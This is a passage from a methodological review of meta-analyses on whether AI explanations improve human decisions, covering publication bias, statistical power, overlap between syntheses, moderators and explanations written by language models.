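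Publication bias is hard to detect when it favors striking results in both directions. If researchers publish clear benefits and clear harms but few null results, the funnel plot can stay symmetric. The average effect might then be about right, but the effects of explanations would seem more unpredictable than they are.

### Selection models and robust Bayesian meta-analysis

A selection model has two parts. The first describes how results would be distributed if researchers published everything, as in an ordinary random-effects model. The second describes how the chance of publication depends on a result's p-value. For example, the relative chance might be 1 for every significant benefit and an unknown value ω for every other result. Software then finds the average effect, the between-study standard deviation τ and the ω that together best fit the published results.

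Suppose that explanations have an average effect of zero, that true effects vary with a τ of 0.22, and that every experiment has a standard error of 0.19. About 10% of the experiments will find a significant benefit. If researchers publish all of these but only a third of the rest, the published average will be about 0.09, the same as in Haag's meta-analysis, and about 25% of the published results will be significant benefits. If the true average were 0.09 and researchers published everything, that share would be about 17%. A selection model is used to detect this kind of surplus, which can appear even when all the experiments are the same size and Egger's test can't be used.

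The answer depends on the publication rule that the analyst assumes. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis reduces this dependence by fitting many models and weighting each by how well it predicted the data. Some of the models include an average effect, heterogeneity or some form of publication bias, and others leave one or more of these out. A simplified, invented result might look like this:

| Model | Probability given the data | Estimated effect |
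|---|---|---|
| Effect, no publication bias | 30% | 0.09 |
| Effect and publication bias | 20% | 0.06 |
| No effect, no publication bias | 15% | 0 |
| No effect, publication bias | 35% | 0 |

The combined estimate is 0.30 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.04. The probability of a nonzero average effect is 50%, and the probability of publication bias is 55%. These results are more informative than a non-significant Egger's test because they show how much the possibility of bias should lower confidence in the effect.

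Neither method would fully solve the problem here. Their simpler versions assume that results are independent and that publication depends on the result being pooled. But a journal might accept a paper because explanations raised trust, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

Haag used only Egger's test, and Vaccaro and colleagues chose not to correct their 2024 averages for publication bias. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer applauded that choice but asked them to explain it. They answered that they wanted to preserve the integrity of the original data and that corrections can go too far. The risk of overcorrection is a good reason to keep the uncorrected average as the main result. Preserving the data is a weaker reason, because a correction does not change the data and they could have published both figures.

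### Can publication bias explain negative synergy?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that publication bias is unlikely to explain their average synergy of −0.23. They expect journals to prefer experiments in which combining people and AI led to gains. The unpublished results would then be worse than the published ones, and the true average would be lower than −0.23.

This argument assumes that journals select for synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of bias in augmentation and suggest that many researchers and journals are mainly interested in it. Selecting for augmentation could make average synergy look worse than it is. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, augmentation was higher but synergy was much lower (−0.54, compared with 0.46 when people did better). A preference for large gains over unaided people would therefore favor experiments in which the AI alone did better.

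The AI was better in 249 of the 370 effects. Weighting the two averages by these shares gives a synergy of about −0.21. If the AI had been better in only half, the same calculation would give −0.04. So publication bias could explain part of the negative overall average, though not the −0.54 in cases where the AI was better.

Negative results can also appeal to journals. According to Nature Human Behaviour, a reviewer of the first version of the paper welcomed its null result as "important for us to grapple with as a field". Both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, so they left out theses and working papers that might have contained unpublished results.

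Their argument does not cover the comparison between results with and without explanations. In the supplement to a preprint of the 2024 article, Vaccaro and colleagues give an average synergy of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. If publication bias raised both averages equally, the difference between them would still be right. But if it raised the average by 0.05 with explanations and by 0.15 without, the true averages would be −0.30 and −0.36, and explanations would be associated with better results. This could happen if journals will publish a paper on explanations even when the explanations fail. If journals instead favoured papers in which a new explanation method succeeded, the true difference would be even less favourable to explanations than the published one. The published tests for bias pool all the results, so they cannot show whether it affected both averages equally.

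### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups, 80% power at the 5% significance level requires roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

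| True effect (g) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 57 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1,940 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 390 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 63 | 76% |

The last column uses the average size of the comparisons in Haag's meta-analysis. Experiments of that size are reasonably good at detecting the 0.52 benefit of AI advice over no advice, but nearly useless for detecting an added effect of explanation of 0.09. At the $4 per person that Alufaisan and colleagues paid, an experiment large enough to detect the smaller effect would cost about $15,500 in participant payments alone.

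If people's scores with and without explanations correlate at 0.5, testing the same people in both conditions would take about 970 participants, compared with a total of 3,880 for two separate groups. However, effects can carry over from one condition to the next, which led Haag to exclude such experiments.

Even Haag's whole meta-analysis had limited power. The published t-value implies a standard error of about 0.038 for the average effect, so if the true average were 0.09, the chance of a significant result would be only about two in three. For the 2022 meta-analysis of 11 comparisons, the chance was roughly one in ten, so a null result was likely even if explanations had the small benefit that Haag later reported.

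### Why significant results exaggerate

With 57 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.37 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, every significant benefit will therefore be at least four times the true effect, and the average significant benefit will be about 0.45, or five times the true effect. About one in ten significant results will, by chance, suggest that explanations do harm.

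The exaggeration is probably less extreme in practice, because the true effect varies between settings and a significant result is more likely where explanations do help. With a τ of 0.22, significant benefits would average about 0.52 and the true effects behind them about 0.34. A designer who read only the significant results would still overestimate the benefit by about half in those settings, and by far more in a setting chosen at random.

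This exaggeration arises whenever readers, journals or reviewers pay more attention to significant results from small experiments, even without misconduct. A meta-analysis avoids it by including results regardless of significance, provided the non-significant ones are available.

### Sample sizes, preregistration and missing data

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked how researchers chose their sample sizes. Of 220 user studies from 2012 to July 2022, 194 gave no reason for their sample size, even though Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Only 11 of all 220 studies were presented as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the omission.

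Studies that justified their sample size tended to be larger (p = 0.009), though the correlation was only 0.18. Planning may lead researchers to recruit more people, or teams with more money may both plan more carefully and recruit more people.

Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and that 127 of these had not justified their sample size. The criterion was strict, since "users prefer" could count as a general claim where "users preferred" would not. They report no evidence that quantitative papers with broad conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061), but the difference was significant when they left out papers that had not yet been through peer review (p = 0.027). These results do not establish that researchers ignore sample size when deciding how broadly to generalise.

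Haag describes preregistering an analysis plan as uncommon in many research areas and for conference papers, but gives no count. The two experiments by Senoner and colleagues show that preregistration is feasible even in a factory or with radiologists. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether each experiment in their 2024 meta-analysis had been preregistered, but the moderator results in the preprint's supplement do not compare preregistered experiments with the others. Such a comparison could have shown whether the preregistered experiments had smaller effects.

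Haag wrote to authors who had not published a standard deviation and excluded eight articles because their authors did not reply. If all eight experiments had found no added effect of explanation, and each had contributed three comparisons, the average effect would have fallen from 0.09 to about 0.07. That change is small, but it would matter because the confidence interval around 0.09 begins at 0.01.

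Vaccaro and colleagues likewise excluded experiments when the original researchers did not supply missing figures. In other cases they calculated standard deviations from confidence intervals, downloaded the raw data or measured values on published charts. Leaving out the effects they had estimated barely changed average synergy (−0.21), so the estimates probably did little harm.

Rong and colleagues recommend that authors report the number of participants in each group, descriptive statistics and the exact variant of each statistical test. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a shared repository for raw data, code and records of how participants used the AI. Such a repository could also give reviewers the case-by-case answers they need to pool results on over-reliance and under-reliance. Meta-analysts could set an example by sharing their own materials. Vaccaro and colleagues made the materials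 for their 2024 analysis public, while Haag offers the dataset on request.

### Repeating an experiment

A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and procedure but new participants. It is unclear how many explanation experiments independent teams have repeated in this way. Some researchers have repeated their own. Buçinca and colleagues ran both of their experiments on meals again and got the same main results, and Ahn and colleagues ran their speed-dating experiment on two platforms. The midpoints of their confidence intervals give these estimates of the effect on reliance, in standard deviations:

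| Effect on reliance | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Global explanation | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Local explanation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The effect of global explanations was significant on Mechanical Turk but not on Prolific. This is little evidence of a failed replication, because the two estimates differ by only 0.06 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.11. The results agree about as well as one could expect from experiments of this size.

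The researchers deliberately changed the set-up for the follow-up experiment on fraud detection, so it was not a direct replication. It reached very different conclusions from the original, but the changes could explain the difference, so the result does not show that the original finding was a fluke.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to repeating a small experiment. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) puts the cost of reproducing its two user studies at about £2,500, or £1,400 for one condition and a baseline. Its authors planned to release the dataset, model, code, tutorial videos and the study itself, because even the way a video presents the task can affect the results. Repeating an experiment is harder when it used a commercial language model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn. Researchers can reduce this difficulty by saving every prediction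 and explanation that participants saw.

A replication also has to be large enough. Suppose a small experiment finds a significant effect of 0.45 when the true effect is 0.09. A replication designed for 80% power using the published estimate will recruit about 78 people per group and have about a 9% chance of a significant result. It will probably fail, and readers may conclude that explanations do nothing. Recruiting 1,940 people per group would give 80% power for that task, but the effect could still be quite different on another.

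## Which results recur across the syntheses and why they differ

The meta-analyses agree that people do better with an AI's help than alone, that adding an explanation changes average accuracy very little, and that effects vary widely between settings. But they draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their accuracy averages leave out explanations written by language models, which made no detectable difference in one recent experiment and raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in another.

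| Synthesis | Comparison | Outcome | Data | Estimate | I² | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI against unaided | Accuracy | 33 comparisons, 7 articles | g = 0.59 | 85% | Includes the benefit of the prediction |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained AI against AI-only | Accuracy | 11 comparisons, 6 articles | g = 0.07 | 57% | Very little data |
| Haag | Explained AI against unaided | Accuracy | 38 comparisons, 10 articles | g = 0.52 | 86% | Includes the benefit of the prediction |
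| Haag | Explained AI against AI-only | Accuracy | 68 comparisons, 23 articles | g = 0.09 | 50% | Treats related results as independent |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | Performance | 106 experiments | g = 0.64 | 94% | Signs of publication bias |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Performance | 106 experiments | g = −0.23 | 98% | Tests explanations by comparing different experiments |
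| Berger and colleagues | Explanations with feedback against explanations without | Synergy | 172 effects | 0.30 against −0.31 | – | Nobody randomised feedback |
| Atf and Lewis | Higher against lower explainability | Trust | 90 studies | r = 0.20 | 78% | Correlation only |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 | Features of the robot | Trust | 11 studies | d = 0.67 | – | Contains no effects of transparency |

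The reviews of reliance, clinicians and study design are not in the table because they count or describe results instead of averaging them.

### Why the accuracy estimates do not conflict

The performance estimates range from −0.23 to 0.64, but they come from different comparisons. For example, in the income cases in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, which all three teams included, the fifty people given explanations did 9 points better than unaided people, 3 points better than people given only predictions, and 11 points worse than the model.

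An employer deciding whether to give staff an AI with explanations needs the first figure. A designer deciding whether to add explanations to an existing AI needs the second, and anyone who could let the AI decide alone needs the third.

Some effects also vary more between settings than others. The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is a fairer measure of this than I², which also depends on the size of the studies. τ is between 0.2 and 0.3 for the added effect of explanation, 0.54 for explained AI against unaided people in the 2022 data, and about 1.1 for synergy. The effect of adding an explanation is small on average, but much more predictable than whether a person and an AI together will outperform the better of the two alone.

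### How many experiments the meta-analyses share

Eight of the nine articles that Schemmer and colleagues pooled are also in Haag's meta-analysis: those by Alufaisan, Bansal, Buçinca, Carton, Lai, Liu, van der Waa and Zhang, each with colleagues. The ninth, by Fügener and colleagues, is the dog-breed experiment, which tested only a confidence score. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled at least three of the eight (Alufaisan, Bansal and Lai), along with Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment on offensive tweets, which Haag also used.

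The overlap matters much more for one comparison than for the other:

| | Explained AI against unaided | Explained AI against AI-only |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the 2022 estimate | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, also in Haag's estimate | 6 | 5 |
| Share of the 2022 weight from these shared articles | 97% | 84% |
| Articles in Haag's estimate | 10 | 23 |
| Of these, not in the 2022 estimate | 4 | 18 |

The average benefits over unaided people, 0.59 and 0.52, are similar, but they come largely from the same experiments, so the second does little to confirm the first. Suppose the shared experiments overstate the benefit by 0.20, perhaps because their unaided groups happened to do badly. If these experiments carry 97% of the weight in one meta-analysis and 60% in the other, the averages would be too high by about 0.19 and 0.12, even though they agree closely.

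Most of Haag's articles on the added effect of explanation are new. The standard errors of the 2022 and Haag averages are about 0.115 and 0.038, respectively, so the older data supply only about a tenth of the information in Haag's estimate. Haag's average of 0.09 therefore mostly reflects new data. Its agreement with the 2022 average of 0.07 still means little, because the 2022 confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30 and almost any plausible new estimate would have fallen inside it.

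Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same experiments as Vaccaro and colleagues, so both articles rely on the same data. The 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro's team is a better check on the 2024 results. The 2024 search ended in June 2023, before most experiments with generative AI appeared, yet the newer data showed the same two main results. Because the same researchers ran both analyses, any mistake in their general approach could affect both.

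### Which moderators agree

| Feature | Who tested it on pooled data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Schemmer and colleagues; Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Significant in both |
| Task type | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | More synergy in creating than in deciding |
| Explanation type | Haag | No significant difference against AI-only |
| Relative skill | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Synergy only where people were better than the AI |
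| Feedback | Berger and colleagues | More synergy with feedback, if the AI gave explanations |
| Participant type | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 and 2026 | No difference in 2024; crowdworkers gained less in 2026 |

Data type is the only feature in the table that two teams tested, and their results agree less than they appear to there. Schemmer and colleagues found a larger benefit with text than with tables. Vaccaro and colleagues tested five kinds of data at once, and their significant result (p < 0.001) shows only that some of the five differ. At least two of the articles behind Schemmer and colleagues' text result, by Bansal and Lai, are also in Vaccaro and colleagues' pool. Neither team tested whether the benefit of adding explanations to predictions depends on the kind of data.

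Schemmer and colleagues also wanted to compare explanation methods but had too few studies. When Haag compared explained AI with no help, results differed significantly between types of explanation (p < 0.001), but this difference disappeared in the comparison with AI-only groups. Haag rightly gives the significant result little weight, because each type of explanation came with different models and tasks, and the difference could reflect how useful the predictions were.

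Confidence scores are one of the few features for which different kinds of evidence agree. They made no significant difference in the 2024 data. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the two comparisons of confidence scores with predictions alone gave effects of 0.02 and −0.03.

Most of the other results come from a single analysis, and some would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The 2024 article reports tests of ten features for an association with synergy. A strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. Relative skill and data type easily meet this threshold. Task type narrowly misses it (p = 0.006), and year of publication (p = 0.015) and type of AI (p = 0.026) also miss it. The team analysed each feature separately, so they could not separate the associations of features that tend to occur together. Experiments on creating text or images probably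 used generative AI more often and appeared later than the rest, so the results for task type, type of AI and year may partly reflect the same experiments.

The result for relative skill is by far the strongest, but it is about AI help in general rather than explanations. The result for feedback is about explanations, but the speed-dating experiment, which randomised both feedback and explanations, did not support it.

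### Factors that the statistics could not test

A moderator analysis can only test features that enough researchers varied and reported. Haag had to leave out several, including whether the explanations were valid and how much users trusted the AI. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler (2025) looked for such factors in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, a review of empirical studies from 2018 to 2024. They call it a qualitative meta-analysis, meaning that they combined the studies' findings by theme and did not average effects. They identified 24 factors that influence how well people and AI perform together, sorted them into four categories, and drew a graph of how they depend on one another.

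Their main conclusion is that the factors interact, often in non-linear ways, so adding up each factor's separate contribution doesn't predict a team's performance. For instance, they argue that people at different levels of mastery may need different levels of interpretation. If an explanation helped experts by 5 points and hurt novices by 5 points, an experiment with equal numbers of each would find no average effect.

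Vaccaro and colleagues had 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis, too few to test the interactions they suspected. Twenty-four factors form 276 pairs, and no realistic number of new studies would let a meta-analyst test every pair.

The review by Göndöcs and colleagues cannot establish which interactions are real. A link in its graph means that studies support a connection between two factors, but it does not show the size of that connection. Because the graph connects 24 factors, researchers can also use it to explain almost any result after the fact. It is more useful before an experiment, as a list of factors to record or vary.

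### Do the averages apply to explanations written by language models?

Nearly all the explanations behind Haag's average effect of 0.09 were feature weights, highlighted words or pixels, similar cases, or short rules. There is little reason to expect the same average effect when a language model writes an argument for its answer. The argument can contain knowledge that isn't in the case, and it can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

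*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports two experiments that compared such explanations with other kinds of help. The participants were science and engineering students who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, which gave them more reason to check the AI than most crowdworkers have. In the first experiment, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles by choosing which of eight images completed a pattern. In the second, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and the researchers picked items so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

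| Task and type of help | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions: prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law questions: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
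| Law questions: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(The 57.0% follows from the two figures before it.)

The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% on the puzzles may be weaker evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes than the researchers first suggested. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the original title began "The Persuasion Paradox", and the abstract said that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. A revision posted on 18 August 2026 dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the correction of mistakes did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (p = 0.055).

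The revision's greater caution is justified. Each group faced 80 wrong predictions in total, and the two percentages correspond to 13 and 30 corrections. With 20 people per group, an experiment has 80% power only to detect differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Choosing the highest and lowest of four groups after seeing the results also makes the gap look more meaningful than it is. Yet a p-value of 0.055 is not evidence that the groups were equal, and a larger experiment could well find a real difference.

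The cause of the difference would still be unclear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, supplied both the predictions and the explanations for one group. A specialised image model supplied the other group's predictions, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot. That group also saw a probability for every possible answer rather than a single confidence score, so anyone who doubted the AI's first choice could look at its second.

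In line with the familiar pattern, overall accuracy on the puzzles was 24.6% for unaided students and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the four groups with AI help, with no significant differences among those four groups.

On the law questions, by contrast, language-model explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over predictions alone. If scores are normally distributed, the published effect size corresponds to a g of roughly 1.5, far above the range that Haag's figures imply for older kinds of explanation. The group given these explanations was also the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but the experiment had no unaided group and so could not test for synergy. The evidence that the explanations helped students correct mistakes is less secure, because the paper prints the same test statistic for that outcome as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably an error.

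The experts' explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, where accuracy on law-school questions with these explanations was within 1.5 points of accuracy with a confidence score. Here they did somewhat better than predictions alone but far worse than the language model's explanations. Results for one written explanation may therefore not carry over to another, even on the same kind of question.

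The results may differ between the tasks because a reader can check a written argument against a written question, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. This fits the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. But the law questions also used a different model, ChatGPT-5, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model or the quality of its explanations.

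Some support for the original worry remains. In the same paper's third experiment, 27 students saw a prediction and then an explanation for each visual puzzle. The explanations did not make them more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. These averages combine language-model explanations with heatmaps. The experiment also had no comparison in which students took a third look without an explanation, so extra time with the puzzle might have contributed to the rise.

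The 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI did not isolate the effect of explanations, so it does not resolve the matter. In individual randomised experiments, gains in accuracy ranged from none detectable with GPT-4o's explanations, to 7.2% for radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning, to the 24 points on law questions. Haag's average of 0.09 is not a sensible forecast for any of these experiments.

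Anyone meta-analysing such experiments would also have to decide whether confidence scores count as explanations, a point on which earlier syntheses differ. If they treated students who saw probabilities as an AI-only group, as Haag's definition allows, the added effect of a language model's explanation would be −3.5 points on the puzzles and +25.5 on the law questions. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, those students would count as having received an explanation.
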